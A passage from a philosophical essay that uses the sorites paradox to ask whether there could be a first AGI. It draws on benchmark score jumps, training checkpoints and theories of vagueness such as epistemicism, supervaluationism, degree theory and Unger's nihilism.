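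On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude Opus 4.6 is 28.8 points above GPT-4, and Claude Opus 5 is another 6.6 points higher. On ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. The larger gain on the index therefore added at most half a percentage point on ARC-AGI-3, since scores can't fall below zero, while the smaller gain added about 30. The curve from item response theory shows how this can happen. With the slope parameter a at 0.2, a model that climbs from 30 points below a benchmark's difficulty to 25 points below gains less than half a percentage point, while one that climbs from 5 points below to level gains 23. Researchers disagree about how many sudden gains are artefacts of scoring. The rise on ARC-AGI-3 also didn't happen in a single release, because Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 in between.

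GPT-6 Astra has a second score from the same day. The foundation obtained the 62.7% with its standard harness, the software that passes tasks to a model and carries out its actions, and uses this score for comparisons with other models. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports only the higher score in its summary and says that the model has reached the benchmark's ceiling.

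Changing the harness added 37 points, more than the difference between Claude Opus 5 and Astra, without anyone training a new model. So before setting out a heap argument, we have to decide whether its series consists of models alone or of models together with their software. If the series switches from one to the other partway along, its steps are not all of the same kind.

Ordinary releases also mix different kinds of change. According to TecAdmin, Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, so the two products differ in which requests they will fulfil. Claude Fable 5.2 is cheaper than Claude Fable 5.1 and, according to Anthropic, up to 30% faster. Reasoning models such as o1 introduced a new way of using a model, which is hard to count as another small step of the same kind.

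Near-perfect scores also make the latest steps harder to measure. On the curve above, a score of 100% would require unlimited capability, so a statistician has to replace it with a slightly lower score before fitting the curve. If a is 0.2, replacing 100% with 99% puts a model 23 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while replacing it with 99.9% puts the model nearly 35 points above. Results on other benchmarks will usually pull the estimate back, but the choice of replacement can still matter, as the title of Tim H's *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (2026) indicates.

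This is a reason to be careful with the newest record. In *The Epoch Brief* for November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. This looks like the largest step yet, up from the 166 that Lee gave GPT-6 Astra. But the institute had changed its method by mid-November, and the website Globaia, which also puts the current frontier at 174, gives GPT-4 a score of 122 instead of 126. The whole scale has probably stretched, and if so, we can't measure the step by subtracting 166 from 174.

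### Finer steps between releases

A defender of the heap argument can accept all this and look for smaller steps inside a single model. Many recent models have settings for reasoning effort, which control how long they work before answering. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* treats that one release as five models, from Low to Max. Max has the highest score on the company's intelligence index. Low is the fastest, at 3.6 minutes per task, and the cheapest, at $1.42 per task, compared with $6.24 for the most expensive version. Epoch AI's data include tests of Claude Opus 4.6 with no reasoning and with budgets of 32,000, 64,000 and 120,000 tokens, where a token is a short word or a piece of one. In those data, all four versions share one index score, so a table of scores hides the differences between them.

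A token budget makes a very good sorites series, because it is hard to believe that a system limited to 64,000 tokens of reasoning isn't AGI while the same system with 64,001 is. But the series covers only what one model can do. It continues into the next model without a gap only if the new model at its lowest setting is no better than the old one at its highest.

Training is another series of small steps. Developers train a model by making many small updates to its parameters, which are billions of numbers, and they save copies called checkpoints along the way. If the parameters start out random, the earliest checkpoints can produce only gibberish. So if a company trains an AGI from scratch, the checkpoints will range from a model that is clearly not an AGI to one that clearly is, even if the finished model is far ahead of everything the company had released before.

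Effort settings and checkpoints therefore support the claim that the steps are small. A tiny change in a model's parameters might still make a large difference to what it can do, however, and outsiders can rarely check because companies seldom publish the checkpoints of their best models. The premise is also now that no single update produces AGI, and a release may contain a very large number of updates. A person can agree that adding one grain never makes a heap and still see a lorry tip a heap of sand onto the road. Similarly, if the next model is far enough ahead of the last, people could agree that its release brought AGI without being able to identify the update that did.

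Smaller steps don't put AI models on a single scale. Further training can improve a model's mathematics while making it worse at conversation. In that case, the later checkpoint isn't simply "higher" than the earlier one, just as Claude Fable 5.1 isn't simply higher than GPT-6 Astra. Effort settings don't form a single scale either, since an employer who needs an answer in four minutes may get more useful work from Astra on Low than on Max.

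Weber and Colyvan's topological version of the paradox requires only an unbroken path, not a ranking. A single training run might provide such a path if every ability changes only slightly, up or down, from one checkpoint to the next. But extending the argument beyond that run to a rival company's model would require another chain of small changes leading to that model, and two models can have the same leaderboard score without any such chain between them.

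## Which step of the reasoning fails

Large jumps between releases can undermine a heap argument about real AI models, but successive checkpoints of a single training run may differ only slightly. We therefore need to know what is wrong with the reasoning when the steps are small, and the imaginary models M0 to M100 are the best case to examine.

Suppose M40 and every earlier model are clearly not AGI, M60 and every later model clearly are, and the 19 models in between are borderline. People would probably hesitate over a wider range, but this one keeps the arithmetic easy. Theories of vagueness differ on whether the series contains a first AGI. If it does, AGI arrives on the day that model appears.

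The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four kinds of response to the paradox: denying that logic applies to vague words, rejecting a premise, rejecting the reasoning, or accepting the conclusion. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell denied that logic applies, because they wanted an ideal language without vague words. Dinis (2017), in *Old and New Approaches to the Sorites Paradox*, replies that this avoids the paradox instead of solving it. Accepting the conclusion is hard because the forward and backward arguments contradict each other. Peter Unger accepts only the arguments that conclude a vague word does not apply, and holds that vague words apply to nothing. Most philosophers therefore look for a fault in a premise or in the reasoning.

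Those who reject the tolerance premise still have to answer three questions, which *Intransitivity and Vagueness* (Halpern, 2018) takes from the philosopher Delia Graff Fara. Is there a sharp boundary at which the premise fails? Why can't we say which step it fails at? Why were we so inclined to believe it?

### A first AGI that nobody can identify

Epistemicists, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, think there is a sharp boundary. On their view, one model, say M52, is the first AGI. Of the hundred conditionals in the forward argument, 99 are true and one is false, namely "if M51 is not AGI, then M52 is not AGI". Ordinary logic needs no changes. We don't know where the boundary is, just as the students don't know the basketball team's minimum height, except that nobody can tell us.

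Williamson explains our ignorance of the boundary by a margin for error. Suppose M52 is the first model that is AGI, and a reviewer correctly says so. She can't reliably tell M52 from M51, and she would probably have said the same about M51 and been wrong. She was therefore right about M52 by luck, which isn't knowledge. She can know that a model is AGI only if the models very close to it are AGI too, so the boundary always lies among the models she can't be sure about.

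The usual objection is that nothing seems to put the line at M52. Words get their meanings from how people use them, and as Dinis points out, people don't use "heap" as if one grain could matter. Williamson replies that meaning depends on use in a complicated way. In his view, everyone's dispositions to use a word jointly fix its boundary, though nobody can work out where it falls. He adds that no theory of vagueness lets anyone calculate a word's meaning from facts about its use, so it would be unfair to demand this of epistemicists alone.

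This reply seems reasonable except when there is a tie. Suppose speakers are exactly as reluctant to say that M50 is AGI as to say that it isn't. Williamson answers that a statement is false whenever it fails to be true, so a tie makes "M50 is AGI" false. But the result seems to depend on which word we start with. If we invented the word "pre-AGI" for models that fall short, and speakers were equally torn over whether to apply it to M50, the same rule would make "M50 is pre-AGI" false, and M50 would be AGI.

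Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov raise a different objection, comparing the belief in a correct but unknowable boundary to the belief that a newborn baby already has a right name because its parents will eventually give it one. An epistemicist would reply that speakers have already set the boundary by how they use the word. If so, the boundary should move when their usage changes. "AGI" is a fairly new term and people still disagree about how to use it, so an epistemicist should expect its hidden boundary to have moved over the years without anyone noticing.

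### Twenty permissible lines

Fine's invented word "nice" had rules that settled some numbers and left 14 open. On his view, our use of "AGI" similarly settles that M40 is not AGI and that M60 is, but leaves open where to draw the line between them. The first AGI could be any of the twenty models from M41 to M60. Fine's theory, supervaluationism, counts a statement as true if it is true wherever we draw the line, false if it is false wherever we draw it, and otherwise neither.

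| Statement | Lines on which it is true | Result |
|---|---|---|
| M50 is AGI | 10 of 20 | neither |
| M50 is AGI or M50 is not AGI | 20 of 20 | true |
| M47 is the first AGI | 1 of 20 | neither |
| Some model is the first AGI | 20 of 20 | true |
| If M46 is not AGI, then M47 is not AGI | 19 of 20 | neither |
| No single step ever produces AGI | 0 of 20 | false |

The forward argument is therefore valid, but twenty of its conditionals are not true, and the general tolerance premise is false. No single step is false, because each of those twenty fails on only one line, so we can't say which step fails.

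Critics object to the fourth row, in which some model is the first AGI although this is true of no particular model. Dinis reports that Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore accept supervaluations as mathematics but think they violate basic principles about the meanings of "or" and "some".

Supervaluationists reply that "it is true that some model is the first AGI" differs from "there is some model of which it is true that it is the first AGI". Only the second would mean that "AGI" had a sharp boundary. Suppose a committee has decided that one of its members will chair the next meeting, but not which one. It is settled that some member will be the chair, although this is not yet settled of any particular member. The comparison makes the distinction easier to accept, but the committee will eventually choose somebody, and speakers of English may never choose a first AGI. The philosopher Rosanna Keefe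 admits that such results are counterintuitive but accepts them because she thinks the theory does better overall than its rivals.

Supervaluationism also faces the problem of higher-order vagueness, because the list of permissible lines has sharp ends. If the line may fall just before M41 but no earlier, a one-point improvement turns a clear non-AGI into a borderline case. This is hardly more believable than a sharp line between non-AGI and AGI. A supervaluationist can say that "permissible" is vague too, but then it is also vague which statements are true on every permissible line, and so which statements are true.

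### Truth by degrees

Degree theorists think a statement can be partly true. If "M40 is AGI" has a truth value of 0, "M60 is AGI" has a value of 1, and the value rises by 0.05 with each successive model between them, then "M50 is AGI" has a value of 0.5, and so does "M50 is not AGI".

To assess the forward argument, we need a value for each conditional. The logician Jan Łukasiewicz gave a rule for this. If the "if" part has value p and the "then" part has value q, the conditional has value

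min(1, 1 − p + q).

"M45 is not AGI" has a value of 0.75 and "M46 is not AGI" has a value of 0.70, so "if M45 is not AGI, then M46 is not AGI" has a value of 1 − 0.75 + 0.70 = 0.95. All twenty conditionals from M40 to M60 have this value. The other eighty are completely true.

Each of the twenty steps therefore loses a little truth. If a statement has value p and the conditional leading on from it has value c, we can be sure only that the next statement has a value of at least p + c − 1. Starting from M40, we get:

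- "M40 is not AGI": 1
- "M41 is not AGI": 1 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.95
- "M42 is not AGI": 0.95 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.90
- "M50 is not AGI": 1 − (10 × 0.05) = 0.50
- "M60 is not AGI": 1 − (20 × 0.05) = 0

The best thing about the degree theory is probably that it explains both why we believe every step, since each is at least 95% true, and why we shouldn't accept them all together. The small losses of truth add up, just as a traveller who starts with a pound and pays 5 pence at each of twenty toll gates ends up with nothing.

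Degree theorists disagree about whether the fault lies in the premises or in the reasoning. If an argument is valid whenever completely true premises would guarantee a completely true conclusion, the forward argument is valid, but some of its premises are not completely true. Kenton Machina holds that in a valid argument the conclusion must be at least as true as the least true premise. By this standard the forward argument is invalid, because its least true premise is true to degree 0.95 and its conclusion to degree 0.

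It is also unclear what the theory implies about a first AGI. Łukasiewicz's logic has two versions of "and". The weak version takes the lower of the two values, and the strong version adds them and subtracts 1, with a minimum of 0. "M50 is AGI" has a value of 0.5 and "M49 is not AGI" has a value of 0.55, so "M50 is AGI and M49 is not" has a value of 0.5 on the weak version and 0.05 on the strong one. No model is completely the first AGI on either version.

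Many people wonder where the numbers come from. Halpern objects that "true to degree 0.3" is itself a precise statement, so the theory replaces one vague statement with many precise ones. Someone who can't say whether M50 is AGI is unlikely to know whether "M50 is AGI" is true to degree 0.5 or 0.51. One reply, which Dominic Hyde favours, is that the numbers are only a formal device and we needn't believe in degrees of truth.

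Halpern suggests a more concrete meaning for the numbers: the share of people who would apply the word. But shares don't follow Łukasiewicz's rules for "and". Suppose each of twenty experts draws a different one of the twenty permissible lines. Ten say M50 is AGI, fifteen say M45 is not, and five say both. The share who say both is 0.25, but the weak rule gives 0.5. The strong rule correctly gives 0.25 here, but it gives 0 for "M50 is AGI and M45 is AGI", which five experts also accept. Dorothy Edgington's version of the theory avoids the problem by dropping the assumption that the value of a compound statement depends only on the values of its parts.

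Real models, unlike those in our imaginary series, may also have no single ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when two reddish patches differ in both hue and brightness, there may be no answer to which is redder, and so no answer to which is more truly called "red". The same may hold for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each of which is better than the other at something. If so, "Astra is AGI" may be neither more true than "Fable is AGI", nor less true, nor equally true.

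### A line that moves

Contextualists think the boundary of a vague word depends on the situation in which someone uses it. *Shifting sands* (Fara, 2000) analyses "expensive" as costing significantly more than the norm, where what counts as significant depends on our interests. Suppose you are choosing a cherry tree for your yard, and two are almost the same height. Distinguishing between them would take more effort than it is worth, so you treat them as the same for your purposes. While you are considering both, the boundary of "tall" can't fall between them.

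The same could be true of "AGI". When we compare M50 with M51, the difference is too small to matter to us, so either both are AGI or neither is. When we move on to M51 and M52, the boundary shifts so that it doesn't separate them either. Each conditional is true while we think about it, which is why the argument is persuasive, but they are never all true at once. Fara's view is also a kind of epistemicism, because she thinks there is always a sharp boundary somewhere. We can't find it because it never falls between the pair we are comparing.

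Raffman (1994), in *Vagueness without paradox*, bases a similar view on how people make judgements. She imagines 50 patches that run from red to orange. Someone who judges two neighbouring patches as a pair sees both as red, but may put them in different categories when judging them singly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a "backward spread" in Raffman's account. When a speaker switches from "red" to "orange" at some patch, she also becomes disposed to call the few patches before it orange, though she has just called them red. If a judge of our models first said "AGI" at M54, she would then say it of M53 and M52 too, so she would never draw a line between M53 and M54.

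The sharpest criticism, a grammatical one, comes from Stanley (2003). *Context, interest relativity and the sorites* argues against both kinds of contextualism, partly by pointing out that we can state the paradox without repeating the vague word. For AGI, it would begin, "If M41 is not AGI, then M42 isn't either, and if M42 isn't, then M43 isn't." Words whose reference depends on context normally keep the same reference in sentences like this. "Jack is tired now and Jill is too" means that they are tired at the same time. If "AGI" works like "now", its boundary can't move partway through the sentence.

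Raffman (2005), in *How to understand contextualism about vagueness*, defends contextualism against Stanley. She denies that vague words work like "now" and compares them to "big" in "That elephant is big, and so is that flea". The flea is big for a flea, so the standard can shift within a sentence even when the word occurs only once. But elephants and fleas are different kinds of thing, and it is less obvious why the standard should shift between M41 and M42.

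Some critics also say that contextualism explains why people fall for the paradox but doesn't solve it, since the series of models exists whether or not anyone is judging it. Raffman's later theory is better placed to answer this objection. She holds that even in a fixed context, a vague word has many permissible stopping places. For example, if we go through the ages of ballerinas in 2024 from 60 down to 20, we may stop saying "old" at 33, 32 or 31.5 without making a mistake. On this theory, each permissible way of using "AGI" has its own first AGI and makes the tolerance premise false. Fine would call "M50 is AGI" neither true nor false, but Raffman would call it true on some ways of using the word and false on others.

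### Accepting each step but not the chain

All the theories so far say that the tolerance premise is less than fully true or, at best, holds only for the pair we are considering. Pablo Cobreros, Paul Egré, David Ripley and Robert van Rooij keep the premise but give up the assumption that we can chain its applications together. In their logic, we can assert a statement strictly or tolerantly. Suppose that only neighbouring models count as similar and that a provisional line falls just before M50. A model is strictly AGI if it and both its neighbours are on the AGI side of the line. It is tolerantly AGI if at least one of the three is on that side. The same definitions apply to "not AGI", using the other side of the line.

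| Model | Strictly | Tolerantly |
|---|---|---|
| M48 | not AGI | not AGI |
| M49 | neither | both |
| M50 | neither | both |
| M51 | AGI | AGI |

Borderline cases are therefore tolerantly both AGI and not AGI, and strictly neither. An argument is valid in this logic if strictly true premises always lead to a conclusion that is at least tolerantly true. This makes each step of the heap argument acceptable on its own. M48 is strictly not AGI, so its neighbour M49 is tolerantly not AGI. But the next step needs M49 to be strictly not AGI, which we haven't shown. The chain of steps therefore stops before M51, which is strictly AGI.

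If we define the first AGI as a model that is AGI and whose predecessor is not, the table implies that M49, M50 and M51 all qualify tolerantly and that no model qualifies strictly.

The main objection is that mathematicians and everyone else rely on using the conclusion of one argument as a premise in the next, and a logic that forbids this seems to give up on proof. Defenders can reply that the restriction matters only where a word is tolerant. An exact term such as "even number" has no borderline cases, so the strict and tolerant standards coincide and we can chain arguments as usual. Chaining small steps is also what produces the heap paradox, so I think a rule against it there is less arbitrary than it first sounds. A harder question is what the provisional line before M50 represents. It has the same status as Hyde's numbers if it is only a device for building the model, but if it is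 real, the theory has a hidden sharp boundary after all.

### A judge who must answer every time

In the forced march, a speaker must classify every model in turn. If she says no to M0 and yes to M100, her answer must change between some pair of neighbours, whichever theory of vagueness is correct.

Letting her say "I'm not prepared to answer" doesn't help. As Halpern notes, we can then ask when she first says that.

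The judge changes her answer every time she goes through the series, but not necessarily at the same model. In Halpern's account, whether someone calls a pile a heap depends on the pile and on her state, including how many times we have already asked her. So the judge might switch at M48 on Monday and at M55 on Friday.

Halpern also has a simple explanation of why people accept the tolerance premise. They imagine being asked about a pile for the first time, then being asked again after one grain is removed. They probably would give the same answer both times, because they would have just made up their minds. They don't imagine being asked for the five-hundredth time. So the premise they accept may be true, but it covers only the first two questions and doesn't support a long chain.

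Tzouvaras (2026) adds in *An observer-based approach to the sorites paradox* that observers don't watch continuously. In his theory, a person who sees a slowly changing object at two consecutive moments never changes her verdict between them. She can change it only across a "watching gap", when she has looked away. This fits AI fairly well, since someone who tries a model in January and its successor in June has missed everything in between. But our judge could look at all 101 models without a break, and by Tzouvaras's definition she would then have to call M100 "not AGI". He relies on evidence that human attention is always interrupted, but a computer program that sorted the models wouldn't need to look away, and it would still have to change its answer somewhere.

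### What consistent judges cannot do

Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov prove a general result about judges of this kind. It involves three conditions, which we can state for our series as follows:

- **Consistency.** The judge always gives the same answer about the same model.
- **Tolerance.** Around every model there is a group of close neighbours that all get the same answer as it does.
- **Connectedness.** Two models that get different answers are linked by a chain of overlapping groups.

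The three conditions can't all hold. If the group around each model contains the models next to it, tolerance requires the judge to give neighboring models the same answer, so she must give M0 and M100 the same answer. This contradicts the assumption that she distinguishes M0 from M100. The paper's proof uses the same idea but is more general and doesn't require a measure of distance.

A consistent judge who gives different answers at the two ends of our series therefore isn't tolerant. If she never goes back to "not AGI" after saying "AGI", we can find her line by asking about M50, then M25 or M75, and so on, halving the range each time. Seven questions are enough to find which of the hundred steps she switches at. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov use this point against epistemicists, because we can discover a boundary in someone's consistent behaviour. An epistemicist can answer that this is only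 the judge's line, and that she might have put it in the wrong place.

When a judge is inconsistent, Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov consider the probabilities of her answers. Suppose the probability that she calls a model AGI rises by 0.05 at each step, from 0 at M40 to 1 at M60, so she says yes to M50 half the time. Her behaviour never changes suddenly, but it isn't tolerant either, because each of the twenty steps changes the probability.

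This is much easier to believe than a sharp line. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov give the example of a big, rusty pair of scales with a fixed weight in one pan. When the pans are nearly balanced, the scales sometimes tip one way and sometimes the other. Adding one atom to the other pan could make one outcome very slightly more likely, even though it seems absurd that a single atom could make the scales tip. In the same way, one small improvement can make people very slightly more likely to call a model AGI.

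We could restore a sharp line by calling a model AGI when the probability reaches 0.5, as happens when a panel of experts decides by majority. M50 would then be the first AGI, but this line would come from the rule we added rather than from the judge.

Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov argue that a probability of probabilities is just another probability, so the probabilities aren't vague in the way the ends of the borderline range were. Suppose the judge says yes to M50 with probability 0.8 when in a good mood and 0.2 when in a bad one, and each mood is equally likely. Her overall probability of saying yes is (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.5. If her mood depends on the time of day, we can include the time in the description of the case.

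These probabilities measure how often the judge says yes, which is different from a degree of truth. The statement that half the judge's answers about M50 are yes can be completely true, and it follows ordinary logic, but it leaves open whether M50 is AGI. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov think that where nothing in the rules for a word favours one line over another, there is no correct line to find. They suggest that the paradox persuades us because we know we couldn't justify any particular line, and we mistake this for proof that there can't be one. If three people agreed that a number is "close to 1" from 0.75 upwards, they would have no good argument against someone who preferred 0.75025, but they could still use 0.75.

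### The order of the questions

If a judge's state affects her answers, it may matter which end of the series she starts from. Egré, de Gardelle and Ripley (2013), in *Vagueness and order effects in color categorization*, tested this with colours. In two studies, participants categorized squares shown in order, so that the colour changed gradually between green and blue or between yellow and orange. The researchers wanted to know whether people would keep using their first colour word for longer than they should, an effect called hysteresis.

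They found the reverse, which they call enhanced contrast. Participants gave up the first colour early. The effect appeared in the comparison task and the yes-or-no task, but not in the third, where participants had to name the colour.

If the same thing happened with our models, a judge going up from M0 might start saying "AGI" at M47, while a judge coming down from M100 might stop saying it at M53. The first judge would call M50 AGI and the second would not, although both had seen the same models.

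This result fits poorly with the simplest account of why the paradox works. If people felt bound to judge each case the same way as its neighbour, we would expect them to keep their first verdict for too long. Egré, de Gardelle and Ripley explain the result with the logic of strict and tolerant assertion. It may be that a person who starts from green applies "green" strictly, and drops it as soon as the squares are no longer clearly green. But the naming task didn't show the effect, so it seems to depend on how the researchers asked the question. The direction of the effect also might not carry over to AGI, because people judge colours by looking but would judge AGI partly from test results.

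*Vagueness, Hysteresis, and the Instability of Color* suggests that if colours are the properties that ordinary colour words name, and the use of those words depends on order, then colours can't be objective. A similar argument about AGI would be too quick. A suitcase has a definite weight, even though people's guesses about it may depend on what they have just been carrying. Order effects show that one person's switching point is poor evidence of where a boundary lies, but not whether a boundary exists.

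### Whether there is a first AGI

The theories agree that the forward argument fails and disagree about almost everything else:

| Theory | Is there a first AGI? | Where the forward argument fails |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | Yes, but nobody can know which model it is | One conditional is false |
| Supervaluationism | Yes, but there is no model of which this is true | Twenty conditionals are not true |
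| Degree theory | No model is completely the first | Twenty conditionals are only 0.95 true, or the reasoning is invalid |
| Contextualism | Yes on many versions, but which model it is depends on the context | The conditionals are not all true in one context |
| Strict and tolerant logic | Several tolerantly, none strictly | The steps do not chain |

The backward argument uses the same hundred conditionals, so it fails for the same reasons. We can therefore reject both arguments without settling which theory is right, and a defender of either would have to show that all five theories are wrong.

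The choice of theory does matter to someone who wants an exact date. If the models appeared one a day, an epistemicist would say that AGI arrived on a particular day and that we will never know which. A supervaluationist would agree that it arrived on some day but deny that it definitely arrived on any particular day. A degree theorist would say that its arrival took twenty days. None of them would say that it had arrived by the day of M40, or that it still hadn't by the day of M60.

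## Does it follow that AGI never arrives?

If any of the five theories is right, someone who reasons forward from M0 is wrong to conclude that M100 is not AGI. Peter Unger, by contrast, argued in *Why There Are No People* (1979) that ordinary vague words are self-contradictory and therefore apply to nothing. If he was right, "AGI" applies to nothing, so no machine will ever be AGI, however capable it becomes.

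### A word with contradictory rules

Unger begins by showing you an oddly shaped object, which he calls a "nacknick", and giving you two rules for this invented word. Anything that differs only minutely in shape from a nacknick is also a nacknick, but some things differ so much that they are not nacknicks.

We can divide the difference between the original and an object that is plainly not a nacknick into a billion roughly equal steps. By the rule about minute differences, every object along the way is a nacknick, including the last one. But the last one isn't a nacknick, so if there are any nacknicks, something both is and isn't one. Unger concludes that there are none, just as there are no perfectly square triangles.

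Alex escaped from Eubulides by taking smaller and smaller steps. Unger prevents this by adding to his instructions that there is no particular limit on the shapes of nacknicks, so a series of equal steps is always available.

The rest of his argument is short:

1. "Nacknick" is inconsistent.
2. "Person" is logically on a par with "nacknick".
3. If "person" is inconsistent, there are no people.
4. So there are no people.

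Most of the dispute is about whether the two words are alike. Nobody taught us such rules for "person", but Unger thinks we absorbed them anyway. To illustrate, he imagines removing someone's cells one at a time, with the best possible life support. No single cell seems to make the difference between a person and no person. So we go from a whole body to a brain in a vat, then to half a brain, then to a sixteenth of one, and eventually we have to say there is a person associated with three cells.

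Unger applies the same argument to "entity with a capacity for thought" and concludes that nothing can think. "AGI" fits his pattern just as well. The backward argument leads from M100 to a chess program that plainly isn't AGI, so Unger would conclude that M100 was never AGI. The same reasoning would rule out any later model.

Since he denies that M100 is AGI, Unger can accept the forward conclusion without contradicting himself straight away.

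### What else would never have arrived

The argument proves too much. "Adult" follows the same two rules, since one heartbeat never turns a child into an adult and some people are not adults. By this reasoning, there would be no adults. There would also be no mammals, because no mother and daughter ever differed enough for only one of them to be a mammal. Anyone who concludes on these grounds that AGI will never arrive would also have to conclude that Britain never industrialised, because one more steam engine never makes an economy industrial.

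Unger's argument also affects our definition of AGI, which compares machines with people. If he is right, there are no people for a machine to match or to replace at work.

So if AGI never arrives in Unger's sense, nothing follows about future technology. Unger distinguishes between using a word to refer to something and the word being true of it. Suppose we agree to call yellow, sweet tomatoes "perfectly square triangles". We can then ask for a pound of them by that name, though none of them is a triangle. In the same way, a company could build a machine that does every job in the country, and everyone could call it AGI, while Unger still said the word was false of it. His view therefore wouldn't help a government decide whether to prepare for the machine. According to *The Sorites paradox* (2012), a book chapter on Unger's revival of the puzzle, some readers interpret him too extremely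 because he calls himself a nihilist, which gives the impression that he believes nothing exists.

### Why Unger accepted it

Unger knew how bad his conclusion looked, because if there are no people, nobody can understand his argument and he didn't write it. He thought this problem showed how much of our thinking his criticism covered.

Unger imagines a society that explicitly teaches its children that anything slightly different from a stone is a stone, and also that some things are not stones. A critic there points out that these lessons are inconsistent. They are inconsistent even if the same criticism, applied to "person", implies that nobody exists to make it, so pointing out that implication doesn't answer the critic. Unger thinks we are in the same position, except that we learned the rules without anyone stating them.

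Unger also tentatively explained how a word can be useful if it applies to nothing. A rat trained to press a bar when it sees a triangle will also respond, though less strongly, to a triangle with rounded corners. Unger suggests that people learn "nacknick" in a similar way. They respond confidently to shapes close to the original but disagree about shapes further away. He thinks there is no fact for either person in such a disagreement to get wrong, so the one with less at stake usually gives way. This is a believable account of how a quarrel over M50 might end, but we can accept it for M50 and still think that M100 is AGI.

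### Why most philosophers blame the premise

Most theorists of vagueness think the heap argument is defective. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is partly because we use vague words successfully all the time. Tolerance is the principle that a tiny change never affects whether such a word applies. If it implies that there are no adults, it is false, because there are adults.

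Unger has to be more confident that a single heartbeat never turns someone into an adult than that his parents were adults. It is hard to see why he would be. His evidence for tolerance is that we are strongly inclined to use words as it requires, but we are at least as strongly inclined to call a fifty-year-old an adult. He needs a reason to trust one of these inclinations and reject the other.

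Unger argues that rejecting tolerance is incredible too, because some stones made of many billions of atoms would then cease to exist if they lost a single atom. This would be a powerful point if we had to choose between accepting sharp lines and denying that there are stones. Unger thinks we do, because he rejects borderline cases. He says it is a necessary truth that a word either applies to a thing or doesn't, which leaves no room for cases in between.

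But a supervaluationist also accepts that "M50 is AGI or M50 is not AGI" is true, even though M50 is a borderline case. In *Nostalgia for the ordinary*, David Sanford gave Unger a different reply, that it takes no miracle to block the argument if some statements are neither true nor false.

Unger's argument has a further problem with negative words such as "pre-AGI", our term for systems that are not AGI. This word seems as tolerant as "AGI", since a small improvement never stops a system from being pre-AGI. M100 is clearly not pre-AGI, so by Unger's reasoning nothing is, not even M0, the chess program. But a system that isn't pre-AGI is AGI, so the chess program is AGI after all. Unger noticed this problem with "not a stone" and called the issues exceptionally difficult. He added that even if such contradictions did follow, they would not seriously discredit his account.

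He hoped that we could eventually replace our vague words with precise ones, though he thought it would be very hard. In *Taking Sorites Arguments Seriously*, Grim argued that the replacements would fail too. One of his examples is the "gizzle gick", which he defines by how closely a set of plastic molecules approximates an ideal shape. He chooses the definition so that any gizzle gick would obviously also be a swizzle stick (a drink stirrer). If swizzle sticks can't exist, then neither can gizzle gicks, even though their definition is precise.

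We can do the same with AGI. Call a system a perfect scorer if it gets 100 on each of our 10,000 tasks. A perfect scorer would surely be AGI in the ordinary sense, so if AGI is impossible, perfect scorers are too. But a perfect scorer is only a system with certain test results, and a developer might build one next year. To avoid ruling this out by argument alone, Unger would have to deny that matching the best humans at everything is enough for AGI. That denial is much harder to believe than the claim that the tolerance principle fails somewhere.

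Unger later gave up the view. In *The Mental Problems of the Many* he treats his own existence, and the reader's, as "a quite undeniable philosophic datum". A 2007 review of his book *All the Power in the World* in the Times Literary Supplement reported that he now believed in people and ordinary things, and thought any adequate philosophy must begin by acknowledging them. Most of his critics had recommended this change, though it doesn't refute his original argument.

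### Arriving on no particular day

People who say that AGI will never arrive often mean something milder, for instance that it will arrive but not on any particular day. The two claims are incompatible, though they may sound similar. It would be odd to deny that Britain industrialised just because nobody can name the day it happened.

Degree theorists accept the milder claim and epistemicists reject it, but both expect that if anyone builds M60, AGI will have arrived by the time it is running.

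Whether AGI never arrives or arrives gradually matters to anyone who has to prepare for it. A legislature could ignore AGI if it believed AGI would never arrive. If it expected AGI to arrive gradually, it would want its laws in force before the first borderline models appeared, and the lack of an exact date would be a reason to start sooner.

### Hikers in a cloud

In March 2026 the philosopher Toby Ord used a comparison to answer another claim, that "AGI" is a useless concept because nobody can say where it begins. Hikers see a mountain whose peak rises above the clouds, and talk about what it will be like to climb into the cloud and then look down on it from above. After many hours they notice a faint haze, which thickens until they can see only ten metres ahead, then nine, then eight. Later it begins to thin, and eventually they all agree that they are above the clouds.

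Ord compares AGI to a cloud that climbers pass through, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to the clear air above it. The climbers could not have said at any point that they were just entering the cloud, but they were plainly inside it at one time and above it at another. The concept also helped them prepare. They roped themselves together because they expected poor visibility, and they brought cameras because they expected a view. Ord thinks that AGI and superintelligence are both useful concepts from a distance but become much less useful as we get close to them.

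The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks a useful concept must have a sharp boundary. It also suggests that vagueness causes trouble when acting too early means giving up a lot. The hikers lose almost nothing by tying on a rope half an hour early, but if entering the cloud meant abandoning the climb, they would argue about whether each patch of haze counted. Similarly, a vague idea of AGI may be good enough for deciding to pay for safety research now, but too vague for a law that requires companies to stop training when they reach AGI.

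Hikers also agree about what a cloud is, and can measure visibility in metres. People who use "AGI" in different senses may be talking about different things, and they will have trouble planning for it together even while it is still far off. Ord acknowledges that people must take care to compare forecasts of the same thing. It is therefore reasonable to complain that "AGI" is too ambiguous to be much use, but that complaint has nothing to do with progress being gradual.

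### Crossing the line without a bang

One can also think that AGI will arrive but that its arrival won't be an important event. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend this view in "AGI is not a milestone", an essay they published in May 2025 on their website AI Snake Oil.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare AGI with the atomic bomb. Building the bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because the explosion was unmistakable and the weapon immediately affected the war and the world order. They expect that AGI will not be obvious when it is built and will not have immediate effects of this kind.

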